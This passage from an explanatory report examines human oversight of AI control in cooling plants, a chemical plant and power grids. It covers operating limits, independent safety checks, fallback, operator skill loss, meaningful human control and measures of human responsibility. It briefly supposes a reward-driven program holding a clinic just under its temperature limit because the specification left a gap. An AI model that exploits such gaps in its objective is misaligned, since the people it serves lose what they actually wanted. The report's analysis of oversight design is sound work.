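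| At any time | An operator can override the program |

Google also kept the program within a narrower range of conditions than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for the sake of safety and reliability. The savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google did not run the two arrangements side by side, so the gap between 40% and 30% does not show how much caution reduced the savings. Both figures come from Google, and the 30% compares the program with the data centres' past performance, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

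*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial that allowed a fairer comparison. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, which supplies building-management systems, to adapt the method for a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months, the AI and Trane's ordinary rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI saved 9% of the cooling plant's energy at the university and 13% at the other site, and kept within the buildings' comfort limits about as well as the ordinary controller.

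In reinforcement learning, a program improves its choices by pursuing a numerical reward, in this case for low energy use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the Trane trials as evidence that the method works in commercial cooling, but describes them as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The trials also took place outside the hottest and coldest seasons. The AI saved less energy when the weather was hot and demand was high, because machines running near full capacity left it fewer choices.

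### Writing down the limits

The cooling program in the Trane trials had 59 limits on its own settings, such as a pump's permitted range, and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. It could be certain of obeying the limits on settings because it chose the settings. Measurements depend on how the plant responds, so the program had to rely on predictions to keep them within their limits.

At each step, it considered about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the first kind of limit. Several neural networks predicted the results of each combination, and the amount by which they disagreed served as a measure of uncertainty. Where a measurement must not exceed a limit u, the program kept a combination only if

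μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread of the predictions, and α determines how cautious the program is. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.0°C and α is 1. A combination with a predicted temperature of 6.7°C passes if the spread is 0.2°C, but fails if the spread is 0.4°C. The program usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it chose a more uncertain one to learn from the result, so someone has to decide how much experimenting to allow in an occupied building.

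The calculation is simple once the limits exist, but Luo and colleagues had great difficulty getting them. A building manager could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but could not define every unacceptable situation mathematically in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left the program with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's ordinary controller broke them too. The engineers and managers had to work out together which limits the building needed.

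A contradiction is noticed when the program gets stuck, but a missing limit may stay hidden until the program does something the limit would have prevented. Suppose a clinic must stay below 25°C and the old controller usually kept it at 22°C. A program rewarded only for saving energy may hold it at 24.9°C every afternoon. This breaks no rule, but the manager realizes that she wanted the clinic cooler and had never specified it.

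The predictions can also be wrong in ways that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Trane's old controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so a model trained on that data could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone. A model that ignores the settings is useless for choosing them. The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as cooling engineers expected.

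### Checks, alarms and the way back

A separate safety system protects the plant only if it doesn't share the program's mistake. If a temperature sensor reads 2°C too low, the program keeps the water too warm, and a safety check that uses the same sensor detects nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues found that the buildings' sensors drifted over time. They could see this when only one chiller was running, because its outgoing water should then have been the same temperature as the water in the shared pipe. Recalibrating a sensor also caused trouble, because it made the readings jump. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses.

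Even a fully independent safety system protects only against the dangers its designers specified. It may close a valve when the pressure gets too high, but it won't stop the program from wasting steam or sending water to the wrong customers.

Alarms for subtler problems create extra work for operators. If a monitor checks the program every five minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of checks, the operator gets about 1.4 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once every hundred days, she will respond to about 144 false alarms for each real one. The guidance warns that AI can add to operators' mental load in this way, and recommends that companies compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults.

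The return to the ordinary controller also has to be smooth. In the Trane trials, the researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each change of controller because the effects of the previous one carried over. A fallback controller likewise starts from whatever state the AI has left behind. The trials alternated controllers daily, so staff knew that the ordinary one still worked because it had run the day before. A company that uses AI control all year won't have that assurance unless it schedules time to run the fallback.

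### A chemical plant in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has described a longer deployment at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Two valves affect the liquid level in the column and the use of waste heat. Conventional automation could not compensate for changes in the weather, so experienced operators adjusted the valves by hand.

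The move to AI control began in 2020 with a program trained on a simulator of the plant. Staff compared its choices with past and live operating data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with them. As at Google, the program gave advice before it controlled the plant directly. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at first typed its valve settings into the control system themselves.

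The AI then ran the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) claims that the products met the required standards and that "basically, no human intervention was required". The plant kept its interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and emergency shutdown equipment, and had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner had formally adopted the program after almost a year of use. Yokogawa also reported that the plant ran stably through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and used 40% less steam than under manual control.

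These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The 40% refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's consumption, and comes from a comparison with earlier operation rather than between alternating days. Yokogawa's accounts also leave unclear how well the program coped with changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same model remained usable after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, while the later account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022 after such a shutdown. A buyer would need to know which is right to judge how often the program needs retraining.

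Operators could stop the program but seem to have been unsure whether they should. A staff member recalled several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if it was all right to stop it. They were nervous because the program moved the valves in ways they had never thought of. Google's operators were also surprised when its program used winter weather to produce unusually cold water, which saved energy. Operators who know that a good program does strange things cannot treat unusual behavior alone as a reason to intervene. They need some other sign of trouble and a clear rule that they may stop the program first and explain afterwards.

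The plant's staff said they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation if something went wrong. For these valves, normal operation meant control by hand, because conventional automation had failed. The fallback therefore depends on operators' skill at manual control, which they no longer need on ordinary days because the AI runs the valves.

Yokogawa has since installed several such programs at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in the use of electricity. It also says operators intervened much less but gives no number, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Fewer interventions could mean the process is more stable, or that operators have become more reluctant to step in.

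### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In 1983, Bainbridge anticipated the problem with this kind of fallback. She argued that automating the easy parts of an operator's job can make the difficult parts harder, because an operator who mostly monitors is out of practice when something goes wrong.

She loses her feel for the controls. An experienced operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, whereas one who is out of practice may overcorrect, wait to see what happens and correct again, making the process swing back and forth. She also loses knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people build up by acting and seeing the results.

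An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Watching the screen more carefully does not solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happens. Designers add alarms for that reason, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The operator also cannot check the program's choices as it makes them, because the program handles more variables than she can, and faster, so she can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

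Good automatic control may hide a fault. Suppose a tank starts to leak, and the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level all day. When the valve is fully open, the level begins to fall, and she takes over a plant with no spare capacity. An alarm on the valve's position would have warned her hours earlier. Operating limits should therefore cover the size of a controller's corrections as well as their result.

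Operators get little practice when a program controls a process 99.5% of the time. They control it themselves for about 44 hours a year. Split among five shift crews, that is less than nine hours each, much of it during faults.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the crew to fly manually. They lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. The co-pilots had received no in-flight training at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings. The accident is strong evidence that people can fail when they have to take over from automation, but weaker evidence that automation had eroded a skill, since the co-pilots had never practised this one. The Volvo experiment with semi-autonomous cars also concerns takeover, not long-term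 skill loss. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause plant staff to lose their manual skills, but they give no measurements.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers thought of, so it is best for teaching general strategies. A company can estimate the cost of practice on the real plant. If Yokogawa's 40% saving is accurate, manual control at Yokkaichi uses about 67% more steam than the program does. Giving each of five crews one eight-hour manual shift a month would take about 5.5% of operating time and raise steam use for this task by just under 4%. Marx and colleagues' "intentional inefficiency" would therefore be fairly cheap here, though it would be unsuitable for a process that becomes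 dangerous under unskilled control.

### What the 2025 guidance asks for

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop. Read strictly, that would rule out the cooling programs, which changed settings every five minutes. But the guidance also describes using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention in a system that acts directly. The person then approves exceptions instead of every action.

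The choice of alarm threshold is important because problems can escalate before an operator notices them. If a tank fills by 2% a minute and an operator needs ten minutes to diagnose a fault and respond, an alarm at 90% leaves her only five minutes before the tank overflows. The alarm would have to sound at 80% or lower, or an automatic valve would have to close without her input.

The agencies want companies to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch, and include possible AI failures in their emergency plans. They should also negotiate with suppliers over when operators can disable AI features and whether the system can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. Otherwise, a plant may be unable to switch to its fallback during a network failure.

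The guidance's firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). These models can invent plausible but false information. Their developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different answers, whereas a safety valve must open every time the pressure is too high.

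A language model that only advises can still create safety risks, even if it is banned from making safety decisions. If it summarises forty alarms for an operator and leaves out the one that matters, she may fail to act, an error of omission that the agencies also recognise as a danger. A company can reduce this risk by keeping critical alarms on a separate display that the language model cannot filter.

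The agencies conclude that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning that humans must keep people and property safe from the physical process. They ask each company to assign roles to its staff and suppliers, and they leave existing legal duties unchanged. The general statement is useful mainly because it rules out blaming the software. It doesn't establish whether responsibility lies with an operator who failed to stop a program she had no time to check or with the engineer who set the program's limits.

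### Power grids and the last time to decide

Grid operators already combine automatic protection with human judgement. Protective equipment disconnects an overloaded line without human approval, and many grids have relays that cut off preselected areas within seconds if a severe shortage threatens the whole system. People handle problems that develop more slowly. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers look for ways to relieve an overloaded line by rerouting power, changing the output of power stations, using batteries or limiting consumption. The engineers test these options in simulations but have little access to automated assistants.

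Staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, RTE and TenneT, helped write the paper, and the main use of AI it describes for grids is still a proposal. An AI assistant would recommend ways to relieve overloads and learn from the operators' responses, but a person would make the final decision. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, suppliers have begun to build AI into grid equipment for narrower purposes, such as predicting changes in the grid's frequency. These predictions give operators more information while leaving them to choose what to disconnect.

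Mussi and colleagues use a measure called the last time to decide, which is the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time the action takes. It helps with the hypothetical power shortage, where the high risk called for human approval but there might not be time for it. Suppose the grid will collapse at 19:12 unless some districts lose power, and disconnecting them takes one minute. The last time to decide is 19:11. If the program proposes a list of districts at 19:05, the operator has six minutes, which is enough to check it. If the proposal arrives at 19:09:30, she has 90 seconds, which is enough to veto an obvious mistake but not to examine the list.

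The company can turn this into a rule. If there is enough time left for a proper check, the program needs the operator's approval before it disconnects the districts on the list, which puts her in the loop. If there isn't, she is on the loop: she can only veto, and the program disconnects the districts at 19:11 unless she has objected. The deadline depends on a forecast of when the collapse will come, so the company needs a margin. If the collapse could come as early as 19:09, the last safe time to decide is 19:08.

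Short deadlines also affect which part of the decision she should make. Mussi and colleagues suggest splitting large decisions into levels, so that an operator might work with an instruction such as reducing demand in one region by 20% while the program works out the steps. In the shortage, she could choose how much each region must give up and leave the switches to the program. This is more realistic in 90 seconds than judging forty districts, but automation bias could still lead her to accept a poor regional split.

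Fallback is harder for the grid than for a cooling plant. Google's program could hand over to ordinary rules that kept the building cool, but switching off the grid program does not end the shortage. The company needs a simple list of districts that operators can use without AI, and it must update the list as hospitals move and residents acquire medical equipment at home. Regular exercises with simulated shortages would test the list and the program and give operators practice.

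The operating limits need the same attention before the emergency. The company might forbid the program to disconnect a hospital, a district with many home ventilators, or any district that lost power the day before. In a severe emergency, these limits could leave too few districts that the program may disconnect to save the grid. The program would then have no permitted action, as happened with the contradictory cooling limits, but people would have minutes rather than weeks to discuss what to do. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which limits to relax first and who may give the order.

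## Meaningful human control and whether it can guide practice

The grid company can decide in advance the order in which districts are disconnected, let the program apply it and give the operator a veto. People disagree about whether anyone would then control which district loses power. Much of this debate is about meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand, influence and answer for a machine's conduct enough for it to count as their own.

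### From weapons to civilian machines

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns on weapons. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. At a review conference in November 2026, states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the agreement's weak wording to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

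The idea spread to civilian systems because they raise the same problem. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions a driver who died in 2016 when his car's automated driving system mistook a white truck for the sky. He wasn't steering, and the engineers weren't there. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems to meet the conditions for blame for a harm. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of meaningful human control as avoiding such gaps.

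Researchers have since applied the idea to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and hiring. Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) reviews the concept in defence, automated driving and healthcare, and finds it more advanced there than in energy or manufacturing. Applying it to plants and grids therefore still mostly means extrapolating from other fields.

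### A theory borrowed from free will

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought policymakers had adopted the principle of meaningful human control without knowing what it meant. They looked for its meaning in the philosophy of free will, where people have long argued about when someone controls an action well enough to be responsible for it.

They adapted a theory by Fischer and Ravizza (1998) about the process that leads to an action. The process must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would usually change what the person does. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to help an injured neighbour in the street and still be unable to go outside. The process must also be the person's own. If a manager knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin, she has to accept blame for the result, because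 she chose the method.

When a person acts through a program, the program becomes part of this process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore apply both requirements to the people and the machine together. They call responsiveness to reasons "tracking" and replace ownership with a condition called "tracing."

### Responding to the right reasons

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base this condition on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. Tracking likewise depends on how a machine would respond if the facts were different. For example, a weapon system should register children if they are near a target, and register none if they are not there.

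A system can have a good record without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in new photographs. It relied on the background, because most of the wolf pictures contained snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The grid program could make a similar mistake. Suppose that people who need ventilators at home have mostly lived near hospitals. A program that avoids disconnecting districts with hospitals will also keep the power on for most of these people, and its record will look good. Then a care home for ventilator patients opens in a district without a hospital, and the program ranks that district among the first to disconnect.

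Tracking does not require perfect reliability, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough. The reasons a system tracks also don't have to be the operator's. If lawmakers have decided that hospitals must keep their electricity, a program that blocks an operator's order to cut power to one may be tracking the lawmakers' reasons. A system can also track bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a machine may be under meaningful human control and still do wrong, just as a person in full control of himself may.

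### Someone who understands

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone. We still blame him, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, because it traces responsibility for the accident back to an earlier moment when he was capable of choosing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing from one person's earlier choices to everyone who designs or uses a system. At least one of these people must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and their own moral responsibility for those effects. A programmer who knows every line of the grid software but thinks of it as a sorting exercise does not meet this condition.

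An aircraft's collision-avoidance system shows how responsibility can shift between people. In an emergency lasting seconds, pilots normally defer to the system, although they can override it. A pilot should check before the flight whether the equipment will let her do what she ought to do. If she skips the check and later cannot prevent a collision, she is responsible for having skipped it. But she also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed and she could not have known, that person may be responsible. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

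### Control without approval and approval without control

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Managers and engineers can decide the order of disconnection in spring, and a program can apply it within seconds on a winter night. They remain in control if the program responds to their reasons and one of them understands what it will do.

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems onto which users offload it, and argues that a "will-extending" system is inherently under meaningful human control, even with nobody in the loop. But it is hard to tell which type a company has. If its managers never decided how to weigh a hospital against heat for ten thousand homes, the system isn't extending their will on that question, even if they later say it is.

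Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why a person operating a system may also lack control over it. She may influence only a small part of the process, while someone else has settled the part that matters morally. She may have too little information or too few options, as when she must press a button by reflex when a light comes on. She may also be too stressed to respond well or have a false idea of what the machine can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity for responsibility. Naming the operator as the responsible person when she lacks these would be unfair, and a court might well reject it.

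### Two designs for the power shortage

The grid company could buy either of these invented designs:

| | Approval at the button | Rules settled in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's role | Has 90 seconds to approve a list | Can veto; the program acts if she doesn't |
| Data on harm | Hospitals and factories | Also a weekly register of medical equipment at home |
| Priorities | The supplier's default settings | Set by managers and engineers after hearing hospitals and residents |
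| Effect of adding 30 home ventilators to a district | None | The district moves down the list |
| Who understands the program | The supplier knows the software but not the district; the operator has never seen the settings | A named engineer can predict the list and knows that she answers for it |

The design with operator approval still fails both conditions. It doesn't track the reason for protecting people on ventilators, because their presence doesn't affect what the program does. It fails the tracing condition because nobody both understands the program and knows they are responsible for what it does to these districts.

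The design without approval passes if the program responds as well to other relevant facts as it does to ventilators. The company should also test the program by changing facts that ought not to matter. If lowering a district's average income moved it up the list while the expected harm stayed the same, the program would be responding to income when it shouldn't.

A system that passes can later fail even if its software doesn't change. When the engineer leaves and no one takes over her role, the system no longer meets the tracing condition. If the register falls six months behind, the program responds to where patients used to live. The operator should therefore check at the start of each shift that the register is up to date, as the pilot checks her equipment, and know whom to call if it isn't.

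### Turning the theory into requirements

Engineers, designers and philosophers have since translated tracking and tracing into four properties that a team can design for:

- The system has an explicit moral operating domain, and the machine stays within it.
- People and the machine have compatible representations of the situation and of the system they form together.
- A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
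- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The term "operating domain" comes from automated driving, where it covers the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. The moral version also covers what the system ought to do. For example, the spare-parts program can send the last fire-pump seals to the most profitable site, but the firm may decide that the program must never do this while another site has no working fire pump. People will disagree about such boundaries and will not foresee every case, so under the proposal people, not the machine, decide when to depart from a boundary.

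Matching responsibility to ability has the most immediate consequences for a company. If the operator has only 90 seconds and cannot see the settings, the company must either give her more time and information or stop treating her as the person mainly responsible.

The team illustrated the properties with automated cars and hiring software. These examples clarify what the properties mean, but they are not evidence that systems with the properties do less harm.

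Calvert worries that interpretations of meaningful human control are diverging, and he derives operating principles from what the main ones share. A basic principle is to separate distal from proximal control. Distal control belongs to people such as regulators and designers, who shape a system's aims over months or years. Proximal control belongs to people and machines close to the operation. In the grid case, the regulator's rule about hospitals is distal and the operator's veto is proximal. Calvert stresses that distal control continues after a system goes into service, because designers and regulators can still change it. A company that moves its operator from approving decisions to monitoring them should therefore be able to say who gained the influence she lost.

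Calvert also describes work on weapons by Amoroso and Tamburrini that applies fairly easily to industry. They distinguish boxed autonomy, where people confine the machine to set limits, supervised autonomy, where people watch constantly and intervene, and denied autonomy, where a person controls every critical event. They propose if-then rules for choosing among these based on what the system is doing, where and how. The grid company's switch from approval to veto when time runs short is a rule of this kind. The company could add that, after the switch, the program must leave out any district with registered ventilators.

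### What the person watching needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) focuses on the person who supervises a system while it runs. The EDPS adopts Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, which include the freedom to override a system and the means, knowledge and motivation to do so. Operators share responsibility for meeting these conditions with employers and suppliers, who the EDPS says should provide support such as time, training and an assurance that nobody will punish a justified override.

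Its examples show how a formal power to intervene can fail in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands to repay welfare benefits. Management rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many passed them on without a proper review. The Polish advisers mainly lacked the freedom to override the program, while the Australian staff were given the wrong intentions by the way management rewarded them.

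Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system by default as if it were deciding alone and to build their safeguards accordingly. The spare-parts firm would then have to ask what protects a remote site when the planner checks nothing.

The EDPS's conditions and the Delft theory only partly overlap. A well-informed and well-motivated operator may still be supervising a program whose priorities nobody chose. The grid program with rules settled in advance could meet the Delft theory's tracking and tracing conditions even on a night when the operator has no time to intervene. A company that relies on real-time supervision also needs to satisfy the EDPS's conditions.

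### Vagueness

Critics have complained about the phrase "meaningful human control" since its early years. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* asks what makes control meaningful, where the threshold lies and who exercises the control. Liu and Xu report that the United States considers the idea subjective and ambiguous, and that there is still no universally accepted definition. A contract that requires meaningful human control gives the buyer little protection if two engineers can disagree about whether the same system meets the requirement.

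Tracking and tracing partly answer this, because a company can test both. To test tracking, it can change one fact at a time in simulated shortages and see whether the list changes as it should. To test tracing, it can give the responsible engineer twenty new scenarios and ask her to predict the first five districts on each list before she runs the program. If she is often wrong, she doesn't understand the program well enough. She should also be able to say who would be harmed and what she would have to answer for.

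These tests still need a pass mark, which the theory doesn't provide. Calvert describes a method for scoring how far each person involved in automated driving can exert meaningful control. Such scores can help compare two designs, but someone must decide what score is good enough. People can apply other vague standards, such as "reasonable care", partly because they can draw on many decided cases. Meaningful human control has few worked examples from industry so far. This vagueness is a strong reason to keep the bare phrase out of contracts, but it matters much less when tracking and tracing are used to find faults in a design.

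### One phrase for several purposes

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that the principle of meaningful human control combined several objections to autonomous weapons. Some critics said machines could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Others held that letting a machine decide who lives or dies is wrong however well it performs. Critics also worried that nobody would be responsible for a machine's mistakes.

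These objections call for different remedies. Making the machine more accurate reduces mistakes but doesn't address the objection to machines making such choices at all. Having a person make the final decision may address that objection while increasing the number of mistakes. Naming a responsible engineer helps assign blame but doesn't make the machine better at recognising civilians.

The two conditions can also conflict. Suppose the grid company replaces its simple scoring rule with a large neural network that uses data on weather, traffic and the age of buildings. The new program may respond to more of the relevant facts, which improves tracking, but the engineer can no longer predict what it will do, which weakens tracing.

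Liu and Xu defend the broad phrase "meaningful human control" because it gives supporters and critics of autonomous technology common ground for negotiation. That is an advantage at the United Nations, where states have to agree on a text. A company has less use for a broad phrase and would do better to write down the purpose of each safeguard, so that nobody thinks a measure for assigning blame prevents harm.

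### Whose reasons count

A program can track only reasons that someone has selected. The grid company wants to avoid compensation claims, factories want to avoid losing a shift, and a resident on the tenth floor wants her lift and heating to work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must respond to the relevant reasons, but they leave open whose reasons those are and acknowledge that choosing them is a decision about norms and values. Two people who agree on the theory can therefore disagree about whether the same program meets its requirements.

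This objection is hard to answer using the theory alone. A program that spares rich districts because its owners care most about their best customers could satisfy a narrow reading of tracking. Anyone who rejects the program has to argue that the owners' reasons are not the relevant ones, which is an argument about fairness and power rather than control.

Adding an operator does not bring in the missing interests either. The EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received AI recommendations. Those who received them were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

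The theory can make the political choice visible, so that people can contest it. The EDPS wants people affected by such systems to help design and introduce them. Calvert discusses a related approach, contestable AI, in which people can challenge a system's decisions throughout its life and reviewers have the authority to change them. The grid company could publish its priorities before winter and let residents, hospitals and the regulator object. An appeal after a blackout can improve the next list, but it can't help a patient whose ventilator stopped during the blackout.

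### Costs in safety and speed

Human control may make a system slower or less safe. The EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", in which slow people hold up a fast program and their biases make its decisions less consistent. A pilot who took a minute to consider each collision warning would endanger everyone on board.

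Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid much of this problem by not requiring approval at the moment of action. But to meet their conditions, the company still has to maintain the register, run the tests and keep an engineer who understands the program. It may also have to choose simpler software. Suppose an opaque program finds the least harmful list in 96 of 100 simulated shortages, and a simple one that the engineer can follow does so in 93. Choosing the simple program would mean missing the least harmful list in three more shortages per hundred.

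The simple program may still be the better choice despite its worse results in the simulation, because the simulation covers only the harms its designers thought of. If the engineer can see that the program ignores home ventilators, and the missing data would have spoiled ten lists in a hundred, her understanding prevents more harm than the simple program adds. If she would never have noticed, the company has accepted worse results for no benefit. The value of understanding therefore depends on whether it leads anyone to find and correct faults, which a company can record.

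### A human decision every time

Some people reject control at a distance for the gravest decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Asaro and O'Connell, who insist that a person must make a decision close in time to each attack. Liu and Xu apply a similar rule to AI in general. They would let it decide routine matters alone, but in high-risk operations such as surgery, they want it only to support the person who makes the final decision.

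The most persuasive argument for this view is that nobody can list in advance every reason that might count against an action. The building managers in the cooling trials could judge a particular situation, but they couldn't define every unacceptable one beforehand. A rule made in advance deals with types of case, and only someone who looks at the case itself can notice a reason the rule-makers never imagined and refuse to go ahead. A program with the same gap will repeat its mistake wherever the case arises. There is also a moral argument that someone facing a grave loss is owed the attention of a person who has considered what it would mean for them, however accurate the system is on average.

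This argument has force when decisions are few, concern identifiable people and leave time to think. A water utility deciding whether to cut off a single household could reasonably require an employee to read the file and speak to the family. The argument is much weaker for the grid operator who has 90 seconds to decide about forty districts. She cannot give each resident the attention that would justify her role, and if she approves the list unread, nobody has considered the residents. Anyone who wants a human to make every decision must therefore also demand that the human have enough time and information, or accept that some systems should not operate.

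### Judging by outcomes

People at the other extreme would choose whatever arrangement does the least harm. Calvert discusses Cummings (2019), who argues that meaningful human control is not enough to make people and autonomous weapons perform better together. People make mistakes when they work with automation, and machines already do some tasks better, so she would certify machines to take over those tasks.

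Outcomes matter most to the people who suffer them. Suppose that in a hundred realistic simulated shortages, operators' choices lead to twelve deaths and the program's choices lead to eight. Keeping the operators in charge would mean four more deaths per hundred shortages. A company that did so would have to tell the families of those four people what the human decision had achieved that was worth more than their lives. The company would find it hard to appeal to dignity, particularly if the operator had only glanced at the screen.

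Outcomes are hard to know beforehand. Calvert reports that engineers have no established way to certify that an autonomous system will perform better in a safety-critical task, or to predict how well it will work in changing conditions. To be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 1% of shortages, the grid company would need to observe about 300 shortages without a serious failure. At one shortage every two years, that would take 600 years, whereas the spare-parts firm makes more than 300 decisions in a single Monday. The grid company therefore has to rely on simulations, and if their designers forgot the ventilators, the simulated death count will omit the same people the program does.

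Calvert sees certification as part of meaningful human control rather than an alternative to it. The certifier is a person in the chain to whom responsibility can be traced, and the machine must still respond to human reasons. This view reconciles the two camps, but it risks stretching the idea of meaningful human control to cover any system that someone has signed off. Tracing gives a reason to reject some of those approvals. A certifier can be responsible for what the program does in her absence if she understands it, knows which cases the tests left out and accepts that she answers for her approval. A certifier who signed because the supplier's test report showed a pass is in much the same position as the operator approving a list she had no time to read.

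## How much the human contributed and who gets blamed

An operator who approves a list she had no time to read has formally made the decision, but she may have contributed nothing to it. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to measure a person's causal responsibility, which is the share of an outcome that the person's own contribution determined. Someone with almost no causal responsibility may still get all the blame.

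### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a person takes each possible action x with probability p(x), the entropy of her action X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A yes-or-no choice has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The entropy falls to 0.29 bits if the answer is yes 95% of the time, and to zero if it is always yes.

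H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about her action that remains, on average, once we know the machine's output Y. Her causal responsibility is the share of the original uncertainty that remains:

H(X|Y) / H(X)

If a planner accepts some of the program's proposals and rejects others for her own reasons, we can't predict what she will do from the proposal, and the ratio is high. The ratio is zero if she always does what the program proposes and 1 if she ignores it completely.

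Douer and Meyer first applied the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, used by an operator who has some information of her own. They assumed that she knows how good the system is and combines the two sources of information perfectly. Her share then depends mainly on how well she and the system can each tell targets from non-targets. If the system is more than twice as good as she is, her share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. She contributes 40% to 60% when both are equally good, and 60% to 80% when both are equally poor, because the system then adds little to what she can see for herself.

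Her share also depends on whether she and the designers agree about which mistakes are worse. If they disagree strongly, a rational operator relies less on the machine, even when it is much better than she is, and her share can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A grid operator who cares far more about home ventilators than the program's designers did would have good reason to depart from its list.

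Douer and Meyer also found that approving decisions and being able to veto them can give the same score if time is ignored. A planner who would stop the same ten shipments under both arrangements has the same influence in each. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because the requirement doesn't ensure the person affects anything.

### Noise that looks like contribution

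Suppose a program answers yes half the time, and the person departs from its answer at random in 10% of cases. Her own answers are also half yes and half no, so H(X) is 1. Once we know the program's answer, there is a 90% chance that she gave the same one, so

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

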